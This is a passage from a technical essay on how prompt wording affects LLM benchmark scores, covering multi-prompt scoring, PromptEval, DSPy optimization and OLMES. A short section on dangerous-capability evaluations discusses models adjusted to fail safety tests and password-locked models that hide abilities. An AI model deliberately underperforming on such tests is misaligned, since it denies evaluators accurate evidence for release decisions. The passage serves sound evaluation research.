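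GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases for LMENTRY and Hard. It reworded the original instruction, wrote new instructions from its own description of the task, or built up an instruction over three separate calls. One team member checked all of the roughly 5,000 paraphrases, and a second person checked 375 of them. About 90% of the LMENTRY paraphrases and 84% of the Hard ones were valid, leaving an average of 240 and 175 per task, respectively. For Lite, Mizrahi and colleagues used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained.

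They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's *W*. If *m* instructions each rank *n* models, and *R_i* is the sum of model *i*'s ranks, then:

```
W = 12 · Σ (R_i − mean R)² / ( m² · (n³ − n) )
```

*W* is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With many instructions, *W* nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings.

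| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest W | Mean W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

All the Hard prompts included an example of the answer format, which may partly explain why their rankings agree more than LMENTRY's. Hard also used only the 11 largest models.

Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 LMENTRY and Hard tasks have at least one pair of paraphrases for which more pairs of models swap places than keep their order. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 175 paraphrases form about 15,000 pairs and a task counts if just one of them disagrees this much. *W* better describes the agreement between a typical pair of paraphrases, and its values for LMENTRY are low enough that a ranking from one instruction is unreliable.

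No single wording was neutral across models. In the LMENTRY instructions, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-Large by an average of 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46. OpenAI's models also tended to score higher with the benchmark's own wording. Their scores with it exceeded their estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and by 21 points on average for davinci.

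### Average, best and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three summary scores. If a model scores *s_i* (between 0 and 1) with prompt *i*, and there are *k* prompts, then:

```
average:   AvgP = (1/k) · Σ s_i
best:      MaxP = the largest s_i
combined:  CPS  = MaxP · ( 1 − (MaxP − AvgP) )
```

They recommend the average to developers presenting a new model, because it measures how well the model performs across different wordings. The best score suits a company that will build one fixed prompt into a product and can search for a good one. The combined score is for someone choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many uses, where both peak performance and robustness matter.

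The scores can favor different models, as in this invented example (in percent):

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Best | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 70 | 72 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 70.6 |
| S | 84 | 60 | 52 | 64 | 65 | 84 | 68.0 |

Model R has the higher average score, but model S has the higher best-prompt score. An evaluator who used only prompt 1 would report that S leads by 14 points, and one who used only prompt 3 would report that R leads by 16. The gap between a model's best and average scores can be even larger for real models. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place with a best score of 74%, but they averaged only 17% and 15%.

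The best score is biased upward because the top-scoring prompt probably benefited from chance. Suppose 240 paraphrases all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 items. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 240 scores will be about 64% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the top-scoring prompt on new items.

The combined score has a different problem. Mizrahi and colleagues compare it to F1, but F1 always rises when one of its two components rises and the other stays the same. The combined score does not, as rearranging the formula shows:

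```
CPS = AvgP + (1 − MaxP) · (MaxP − AvgP)
```

The score equals a model's average across prompts plus a bonus that shrinks to zero as its best score on any prompt approaches 100%. A model with an average of 50% and a best score of 75% gets 56.3%. With the same average and a best score of 95%, it would get only 52.3%.

A model can even come out ahead when it is worse on both measures. This has happened on the public leaderboard of EVALITA, an Italian evaluation initiative that ranks models by the combined score. On a task about frequently asked questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, two models have these scores:

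| Model | Average | Best | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite | 51.0 | 91.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.7 | 99.0 | 54.1 |

Publishing the average and the best score side by side avoids this problem.

### PromptEval: estimating 100 scores from a small sample

Testing one model with 100 templates on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million calls. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval to estimate the same 100 scores from a small share of those calls:

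1. The evaluator draws up a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. Each cell will hold a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one.
2. The program chooses a small sample of cells to test. It repeatedly takes one of the templates it has used least and pairs it with one of the least-used questions, so that the sample covers every template and question about equally.
3. It fits a statistical model to the results, in which *θ_i* describes how well template *i* works and *β_j* how hard question *j* is:

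```
P(correct with template i on question j) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(θ_i − β_j) ) )
```

4. It fills every untested cell with the probability from this formula and averages each row, which gives an estimated score for each template.
5. It sorts these scores to get the whole distribution, including the median and the extremes.

Suppose a subject has 100 questions, and a model has answered eight of them using one template, six correctly. If the formula gives an average probability of 0.70 that the model would answer the other 92 correctly, the estimated score is (6 + 92 × 0.70)/100, or 70.4%. The eight results alone would give 75%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

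Eight results are also too few to estimate *θ_i* well. The better versions of PromptEval therefore predict it from the template's text, for instance from the number of colons and line breaks, or from an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's content). Results from one template then help to estimate the scores of similar templates.

The formula assumes that a good template helps with every question, which Sadrieh's results contradict. The assumption causes less error in PromptEval's estimates, which cover many questions, than it would in predictions about single answers.

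Polo and colleagues checked the estimates against full grids from MMLU, LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. On MMLU, they could accurately estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates with as many evaluations as two ordinary single-prompt runs, or 2% of the grid. Across all three benchmarks, they put the number needed at two to four such runs. With 200 results per task, or about 1% of the grid, they could estimate the median accurately, but the highest and lowest scores usually needed more. PromptEval's advantage over averaging each template's results shrank when they used only a fifth as many templates.

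Polo and colleagues suggest comparing models by their estimated median score for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for users with no prompt-writing experience. The 95th percentile is less sensitive to one prompt that happens to score well than the best score is.

Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates, which differed in punctuation and spacing rather than wording. Each model's average score over the 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models.

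As in the FormatSpread experiment, the typical difference between templates is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst. Scores from two templates picked at random would differ by two or three points here, or two or three answers in a subject with 100 questions. But no template could serve as a standard for all models, because the models agreed poorly on which templates worked best (*W* was at most about 0.25 in any subject).

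### Cost

Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main test partly because running everything on GPT-4 alone would have cost thousands of dollars.

PromptEval avoids most of those extra model calls. An evaluator who wants only the average can more simply draw a random paraphrase for each item, as Mizrahi and colleagues did for OpenAI's models, repeating the process 20 times. Even a single pass gives an unbiased estimate of the average and needs no more calls than an ordinary run. This works for the same reason as drawing fresh worked examples for each item, as Li and colleagues do. The best score still takes more calls, because finding the best prompt requires a search.

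Checking the paraphrases by hand may be unnecessary. Mizrahi and colleagues compared the model rankings with and without the invalid paraphrases, and Kendall's tau averaged at least 0.95 for each of the three summary scores. They left out one LMENTRY task, where they suspected an error in the scoring program.

### Adoption and the choice of prompts

Few benchmarks seem to have adopted multi-prompt scoring in 2025 and 2026, and the clearest cases are national-language benchmarks for open models. Magnini, Madeddu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Leaderboard for Benchmarking LLMs on Italian* that most benchmarks still use one arbitrarily chosen prompt per task. Their EVALITA leaderboard, which listed 23 open models at the time, reports all three of Mizrahi and colleagues' scores.

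*NorEval* (2025), a Norwegian benchmark with 24 datasets, has four to six prompts per dataset, which native speakers wrote or translated. It reports the best score that each of its 19 models achieved across these prompts. *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) also takes the best result, from six prompts for each of the two written forms of Norwegian. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026), a report from a model developer, includes results on *NorEval*, though its overall scores are identical to those *NorEval* had already published. Leading laboratories show little sign of adopting multi-prompt scoring. When Google and Microsoft competed over MMLU, each advertised the result of one favorable method.

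The Italian and Norwegian benchmarks both use multiple prompts, but the Italian one ranks models by their combined score and the Norwegian one by their best score. Their results would therefore not be comparable even if the tasks and prompts were identical. *NorEval* chose the best score to reduce the effect of prompt sensitivity. This prevents one unsuitable prompt from lowering a model's score, but it also hides how badly the model does with the other prompts.

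Polo and colleagues concede that using many prompts replaces the problem of choosing one prompt with that of choosing a set. The Italian benchmark *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice can matter. Of its six templates for multiple-choice tasks, two list the options and use letter scoring, while the other four leave the options out and use full-answer scoring.

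On the task about frequently asked questions, one of the models used in development scored 98.0% with a template that lists the options and 28.9% with the plain question. Guessing would score 25%. Correcting for answer length raised the lower score to 39.9%, so the scoring rule explains part of the gap, as it did in the 2023 dispute over MMLU.

The leaderboard shows the same split. Mistral-Large, its top model, has a best score of 99.5% on this task, an average of 54.2% and a standard deviation of 35.1 points. Those figures fit two scores near 99% and four near 32%. If four of the six templates had listed the options instead of two, the average would have been about 77%. The 20 highest-ranked entries all have combined scores between 51% and 55% on this task, so the task barely distinguishes between them. Averaging makes sense for prompts that pose the same test in different words, as Messing's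 method requires, but these six templates do not all pose the same test.

The prompt set also depends on how its designers filtered it. Magnini, Madeddu and colleagues started with about 20 candidate prompts per task and discarded those that did poorly across the development models. This removes confusing prompts but also favors models that respond to prompts the way the development models did.

A paraphrase can be valid even if people wouldn't use it. Mizrahi and colleagues' sets reflect how GPT-3.5-Turbo words instructions, and the average gives an odd phrasing the same weight as a common one. The prompts native speakers wrote for *NorEval* may be closer to real use, but there are too few to show how often users write each kind. An average over paraphrases can show that a model's lead doesn't depend on one wording, but it would estimate users' experience only if the prompts were a representative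 sample of what users write.

### Whether it still pays for newer models

Hua and colleagues raise the most serious doubt about the proposal, since they attribute most prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring. Mizrahi and colleagues scored the BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, which they considered fair but acknowledged was strict. Some of the disagreement they found between rankings may therefore come from the scoring, and fixing that with a better rule for extracting answers would take less work than testing hundreds of paraphrases.

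Researchers still need to test several prompts when they use a judge model, because the judge has a prompt too. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded judging prompts and had it rate four models of similar ability on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended replies. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of the prompts. Hua and colleagues used their judge for an easier task, comparing a reply with a known correct answer.

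Worked examples can also reduce the variation. On EVALITA's leaderboard, the standard deviation of Mistral-Large's scores across the six prompts changes as follows when the prompt includes five examples:

| Task | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 17.7 points | 1.0 |
| Textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) | 13.2 points | 1.9 |
| Frequently asked questions | 34.4 points | 35.1 |

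The examples probably show the model what kind of answer to give, which makes the wording of the instruction less important. They don't help on the last task, where the templates differ in more than wording.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how much prompt wording affects scores. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five chat models on 120 tasks and reports that some kinds of rewording, such as changing word forms, can improve performance significantly. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared an English and a Spanish model, each with about a billion parameters, on school science questions. The Spanish model trailed the English one by 5.3 points when its prompts used the English labels "Question" and "Answer", and by 4.0 points when they used Spanish labels. Epoch AI found no significant difference between prompts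 on GPQA Diamond for gpt-oss, a much stronger reasoning model.

A full study of 100 paraphrases would therefore probably change a leading model's score on a large benchmark very little. Drawing a random paraphrase for each item is still worthwhile, since it needs no extra calls and keeps the result from depending on one wording. The larger study is more useful for small models, single subjects and narrow tasks, where a few points often decide the ranking.

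## Tuning the prompt to each model: HELM with optimized prompts

An average over many prompts describes typical performance. Some evaluators want a score as close as possible to the best a model can do, which means finding a good prompt for each model separately. Harding and Sharadin's argument that each model should face the conditions in which it does best points the same way. In the notation of the first section, the target is:

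```
ceiling(m) = the largest S(m; D, t, e, g, x) over all templates t and sets of examples e
```

Nobody can try every prompt, so apart from noise, any measured score is a lower bound on this ceiling. If a model reliably solves the tasks with one prompt, that shows it can solve them (unless it has already seen the answers), but failing with one prompt doesn't show that it can't, because another prompt might work.

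### When a low score is evidence of safety

This asymmetry matters most when a developer cites a low score to argue that a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of 400 hacking tasks, and its new model solves 44%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 49%, so the model seems to be below the threshold. But if a better prompt would add six points, the model is at the threshold. The interval doesn't include this effect because it covers only random variation, and a poor prompt lowers the score in every run.

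METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, aims to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on it. Its guidelines (METR, 2024) note that users may try many prompts and tools, and that someone who steals a model can retrain it. Outside evaluators may also suspect a developer of adjusting a model to fail the specific test tasks. This is harder to get away with if the evaluator actively tries to make the model succeed.

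The guidelines tell evaluators to improve the prompts, tools and training on a development set of tasks, then run a separate test set. What they do about a failure on the test set depends on its cause:

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The prompt cuts off part of the task, or the model ignores a simple format | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
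| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it if a fix on the development set didn't carry over |

Yi-34B-Chat's below-chance score on GPQA Diamond would be a spurious result under this scheme. By the practical test in a companion protocol from METR (2024), the evaluator has done enough if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score.

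METR called these guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It has since adopted the same split between development and test tasks for its regular measurements of AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run each task in a larger test set six times.

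Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. It also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. This makes models harder to compare, because an evaluator who knows one model well will probably bring out more of its ability than of other models' abilities.

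*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises using few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting consistently when comparing a new model with an earlier one. To find out whether a model has a particular dangerous skill, it recommends "maximal capability evaluations", which use as much elicitation as a realistic attacker would attempt, plus some margin for techniques discovered later.

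Elicitation is also becoming a formal requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and lists prompt engineering as an example. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), a network of evaluators, issued guidance on elicitation experiments for third-party testers. Published reports have often left out details of their elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave a well-developed list of elicitation conditions.

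### How DSPy searches for a prompt

Tuning prompts by hand is slow and depends on the evaluator's skill. Automatic prompt optimization uses software to search for better prompts. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) connected HELM to DSPy, a programming framework that treats the instruction and the worked examples as variables to optimize. They first titled the study *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, then expanded it and retitled it *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*.

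Their baseline is HELM's fixed zero-shot prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning. They compared it with four DSPy methods:

- *Zero-Shot Predict* puts HELM's instruction into DSPy's template, which labels the input and output fields.
- *Zero-Shot CoT* adds a field for reasoning before the answer.
- *BFRS* (Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search) keeps the reasoning field and searches for up to three worked examples.
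- *MIPROv2* also keeps the reasoning field, and searches for the instruction and the examples together.

Only BFRS and MIPROv2 tune the prompt to the model. BFRS first has the model answer questions from the benchmark's training data. It saves the correct answers, along with the model's reasoning, as candidate examples. It then draws random sets of these examples, tests each set on validation questions, and keeps the set with the highest score.

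MIPROv2 collects examples in the same way and has a language model propose instructions, based on a summary of the dataset and the results so far. One instruction for medical calculations cast the model as an expert in a busy emergency room with a patient's life at stake. (Vaugrante and colleagues found no significant benefit from expert roles or emotional appeals.) The software then repeats this loop:

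1. It divides the combinations it has tried into a high-scoring group and the rest.
2. It estimates how common a combination *v* is in the high-scoring group, *ℓ(v)*, and among the rest, *g(v)*.
3. It tries the combination with the highest ratio *ℓ(v)/g(v)* on a small batch of validation questions.
4. From time to time, it tests the leading combinations on the full validation set.

Suppose the high-scoring group contains 5 of 20 trials. Instruction A appears in three of those five and in three of the other 15, so the ratio of its frequencies in the two groups is 0.6/0.2, or 3. Instruction B appears in one of the five and six of the other 15, for a ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If both instructions were paired with the same examples, the next trial would use A because its ratio is higher. At the end, the software returns the combination with the best score on the full validation set.

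### What the optimized prompts changed

The seven benchmarks cover general reasoning, science, mathematics and medicine. In the latest version of the study, which has six models, structured prompts raised scores by 6 points on average and changed the rankings on five benchmarks. In the first version, which had four models, they raised scores by 4 points on average and changed the rankings on three. If the results for those four models stayed the same, the two added models must have gained about 10 points on average. One of them, the small open model Qwen3 4B, gained the most of the six.

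The table gives the first version's average scores over the seven benchmarks. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 64.8% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 70.9% |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 65.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% | 73.2% |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 69.4% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| BFRS | 69.3% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 73.1% |
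| MIPROv2 | 69.8% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 73.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for reasoning. The better of the two search methods beat Zero-Shot CoT by less than half a point for three of the models, and neither beat it for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study is therefore good evidence that HELM's prompt understated these models' performance, but weak evidence that each model needs its own prompt. One shared prompt with a request to reason would have captured nearly all of the gain. Zero-Shot CoT also adds only 164 tokens to each question, while MIPROv2 adds about 1,800. Aali and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters little once the model reasons, though they found that optimization can help smaller open models more.

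The reasoning model o3 Mini did best with Zero-Shot Predict, which doesn't ask for reasoning or search for a better prompt. Moving HELM's instruction into DSPy's template raised the model's GPQA score from 57.6% to 66.6%. Since the model reasons with either prompt, much of that rise may come from differences in the answer format or in how answers are extracted.

The three reversals in the first version are not equally convincing:

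| Benchmark (1,000 questions each) | Model | HELM's prompt | Model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini | 34.0% | 34.7% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.3% |

GPT-4o's new 6.5-point lead on GSM8K is too large to be due to chance, but both leads on MMLU-Pro are small enough to be noise. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, Claude closes a 13-point gap. That matters more than the change in ranking, because Claude ends up ahead by only six questions in 1,000.

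The models' rankings did not change on other benchmarks. On MedBullets, a set of medical exam questions, the weakest of the six models gained 10.7 points with its best prompt and the strongest gained 1.3, but the order stayed the same.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Aali and colleagues tested three prompts on MedCalc-Bench with and without a reasoning field, keeping the instructions and examples the same. Adding the field raised the average score from 8.7% to 21.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 19.9% to 26.8% for GPT-4o. The standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 3.5 points to 1.0 for Qwen3 4B and from 1.0 to 0.2 for GPT-4o. Three prompts are a small sample, but the result fits Epoch AI's finding that the choice of prompt hardly affected the scores of gpt-oss, which always reasons.

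Aali and colleagues call each model's best score its performance ceiling. That term is too strong, because they tried only a few methods and capped outputs at under 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. They also argued in the first version of the paper that structured prompts make estimates more robust, because the standard deviation of a model's scores across the seven benchmarks fell by about 2 points. But that figure mainly reflects how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty, not how sensitive the model is to the prompt.

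In the latest version, Qwen3 4B with an optimized prompt scored slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on HELM's public leaderboard and close to GPT-4o's 81.7%. This comparison repeats the problem with Google's Gemini Ultra launch, because the larger models' scores came from the leaderboard's standard setup. It shows how much a prompt can improve Qwen3 4B's score, but not how the models would rank if all of them had optimized prompts.

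### Effort and luck in a prompt search

As with Mizrahi and colleagues' best score, part of the gain from a search is luck on the questions used for tuning. The rest comes from prompts that really are better. If true accuracy varies between prompts with standard deviation *σ_t*, and chance adds independent errors with standard deviation *σ_e*, the expected gains from picking the best of *k* prompts are:

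```
gain on the tuning questions = E_k · √(σ_t² + σ_e²)
gain on new questions        = E_k · σ_t² / √(σ_t² + σ_e²)
```

Here *E_k* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose *σ_t* is 2 points and *σ_e* is 3 points, which is about right for 250 questions and a score near 65%:

| Prompts tried | Gain on the tuning questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
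| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 2.8 |

About two-thirds of the apparent gain is luck and disappears on new questions. The rest persists, but its size depends on how many prompts the developer tries. If one developer tries 100 prompts and another tries one, two equally capable models will differ by nearly 3 points even on questions that neither developer has seen.

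Aali and colleagues kept HELM's test questions out of the prompt search, which removed most of the effect of luck on the scores. Luck still affects the reversals somewhat, because they picked each model's best method by its test scores. They also ran each search only once, so their confidence intervals don't account for the chance that another search would find a better or worse prompt.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested whether the best prompt stays the best. They ran 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of questions from each of two benchmarks. These are the results with 200 questions per sample:

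| Model | Benchmark | Average rank correlation between samples | Pairs of samples with the same best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 10% |

The same prompts mostly score well or badly across samples, but the top prompt is rarely the same. Du and colleagues found that the order changes mainly among prompts with similar average scores. Choosing a prompt that isn't the best may therefore lower accuracy only slightly, but an evaluator who has run one search can't claim to have found a model's best prompt.

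As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest mean:

```
LCB = mean score − z · (standard deviation / √K)
```

*K* is the number of samples, and they set *z* to 1. The rule penalizes prompts whose scores vary a lot. They tested it by choosing a prompt on four samples and scoring that prompt on the fifth. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the rule did better than the plain mean in six, worse in four and the same in eight. Its largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, came with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The rule is a sensible precaution, but these results don't show that it reliably helps.

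### From last place to first

Search engines and other software use embedding models to compare texts by meaning. Many of these models accept a short instruction along with the text. The usual benchmarks use a single instruction per task, which the model's developer may supply.

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six such models on 11 datasets with about 40 instructions per dataset. They ranked the models by adding up points for each model's place on each dataset. By choosing the instructions, they could put any of the six in first place, including bge-small, which ranked last with the default instructions.

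That result occurs only when the favored model gets its best instructions and all its rivals get their worst. The effect was smaller when the rivals kept their default instructions. For example, bge-large rose from fifth place to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present the extreme case as an upper bound, since developers who submit to a public leaderboard set only their own prompts. But a developer who tests rivals' models for a launch announcement controls all the prompts.

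Most of the models' published scores were above the median for the instructions tested. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. They call it prompt hacking, and stress that it need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. The high scores may also have an innocent explanation, since a model may do better with the instruction its developer intended for it. For some tasks, the published scores of the BGE models were far too low, which a developer choosing prompts to raise scores would have avoided. All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the instruction.

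### Conditions for a fair contest

A comparison of tuned models should put the same effort into tuning each one, including the number of prompts tried, the number of tuning questions, and any manual work. Using the same optimizer for all models makes this easier, and Aali and colleagues report that their most expensive optimization run cost less than $10. Human effort is harder to equalize, so a developer that has spent months prompting its own model has an advantage that won't appear in a count of trials.

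Evaluators also have to keep the tuning questions separate from the test questions, and they should use the tuning questions to make every choice, including which search method to use. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign of overfitting. Repeating the search with different random seeds would show how much of a small lead is due to luck in a single search.

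Finally, evaluators should publish the untuned score, the tuned score and the search budget. On MedCalc-Bench, readers could see that Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed o3 Mini by 13 points with HELM's prompt but drew level when tested with its best prompt. Those results could lead someone who plans to write a quick prompt to choose a different model from someone who plans to optimize one. Aali and colleagues warn that their method could encourage leaderboard gaming if evaluators don't report search budgets or standardize the kinds of prompts they allow.

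Safety tests need different safeguards because a developer may gain from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, whereas it gains from a high score on a leaderboard. If a score falls significantly after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs, METR therefore regards the drop as evidence of gaming. METR also suggests trying the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the procedure can recover that ability. Evaluators don't need to give each model an equal budget in such tests. They should spend the most effort on the models closest to the danger threshold, where a few missed points could change the decision.

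## Fixing or disclosing the prompt: OLMES and the NIST draft

When evaluators write or tune their own prompts, their scores come from different tests. OLMES, a standard that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, addresses this by prescribing the prompt, so that everyone runs the same test. Draft guidelines that NIST published in January 2026 instead let evaluators choose the prompt and ask them to justify and report it.

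### The OLMES template and examples

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) specifies how to run ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge, on base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. HELM and Hugging Face's leaderboard already tested every model the same way, but most developers used other setups in their own reports. Gu and colleagues think this was partly because the organizers of HELM and the leaderboard had not always explained their settings, so *OLMES* gives reasons for each of its own choices.

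OLMES has two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the train question from the first section looks like this (without the worked examples):

```
Question: A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?
 A. 65 minutes
 B. 85 minutes
 C. 125 minutes
 D. 145 minutes
Answer:
```

This format uses letter scoring. The cloze format leaves out the options and uses full-answer scoring:

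```
Question: A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?
Answer:
```

Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter so that the "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" are the same token. Most tokenizers encode a letter at the start of a line differently from the same letter after a space. They kept MMLU's original topic line but added no other general instructions, partly because an earlier study had found that naming the subject hardly changed the rankings.

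Each prompt includes five worked examples, which Gu and colleagues picked by hand from the benchmark's training data. They checked the examples' quality and balanced the correct letters, so that a model would not see, for example, four A's and one B. The number of examples had previously varied widely. Hugging Face's leaderboard used 25 for ARC-Challenge and 10 for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which HELM used none. Gu and colleagues chose five to limit computation and because earlier work had found that more examples rarely make a meaningful difference. They also report that scores stay stable with other examples chosen by the same rules.

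The cloze format needs a correction for answer length, and OLMES compared four methods on 15 models. On HellaSwag, dividing the log-probability by the number of characters gave the best score for every model. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, every model scored best when the log-probability of the answer without the question was subtracted. OLMES therefore prescribes different corrections for different benchmarks.

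Gu and colleagues prescribe no length correction for the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, even though dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters slightly helped some models. It helped only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.41 and "yes" 0.30, the corrected values are −0.45 and −0.40, and "yes" wins.

### Taking the better of two formats

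The choice between the two formats affects scores much more than these details do. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored near chance in the multiple-choice format but above chance in the cloze format. The strongest, Llama-3-70B, scored 93.7% with multiple choice and 69.0% with cloze.

Gu and colleagues also tracked one model, OLMo-7B-0424, during training. On MMLU, it scored at chance in the multiple-choice format until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. After that, its multiple-choice score overtook its cloze score, which leveled off. Using only one format would therefore give misleading scores for some models. Under OLMES, evaluators run every model in both formats on each benchmark, report the better score, and note which format produced it.

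The effect on published comparisons can be large. These are ARC-Challenge scores for four models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Hugging Face leaderboard (cloze, 25 examples) | Meta's Llama 3 model card (multiple-choice, 25 examples) | OLMES (better format, 5 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1% | 53.7% | 54.2% (cloze) |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% (multiple-choice) |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.2% | 78.6% | 79.3% (multiple-choice) |
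| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | – | 78.6% (multiple-choice) |

On the leaderboard, Llama-3-8B led Llama-2-13B by 0.8 points. Under OLMES, it leads by 12.0.

Under this rule, OLMES doesn't give every model quite the same prompt. Llama-2-7B's score comes from one format and Llama-2-13B's from the other. Mixing formats does little harm here, since the gap between the two models is 13.1 points under OLMES and 13.9 when both get the multiple-choice format. This is also likely to hold more generally, because the reported format switches at the point where a model does equally well in both, so the score doesn't suddenly jump.

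Picking the higher of two noisy scores slightly raises the result. For a model that scores 75% in both formats on 1,000 questions, the expected gain from luck is at most about 0.8 points. The rule is in effect a limited version of Harding and Sharadin's proposal to test each model under the conditions that suit it best, since every model is tested in exactly two formats.

### The highest score or the clearest signal

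OLMES was still a reference point in October 2026, when *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) criticized its developers, Gu and colleagues, for choosing settings based on convention and the accuracy each setting yields. A setting that produces high scores may still be poor at showing which of two models is better.

Qian and colleagues instead compared evaluation setups on three properties, using checkpoints saved during training. Scores should rise as training goes on, the best model should stand well clear of chance, and the ranking of models should hold from one checkpoint to the next. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, and then three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each setting, they counted how often an option beat its alternatives when nothing else changed:

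| Option | Share of comparisons won, 2B models | Share won, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice format | 20% | 38% |
| Scoring by the probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Scoring answers as right or wrong | 6% | 37% |
| A single prompt per task | 37% | 35% |

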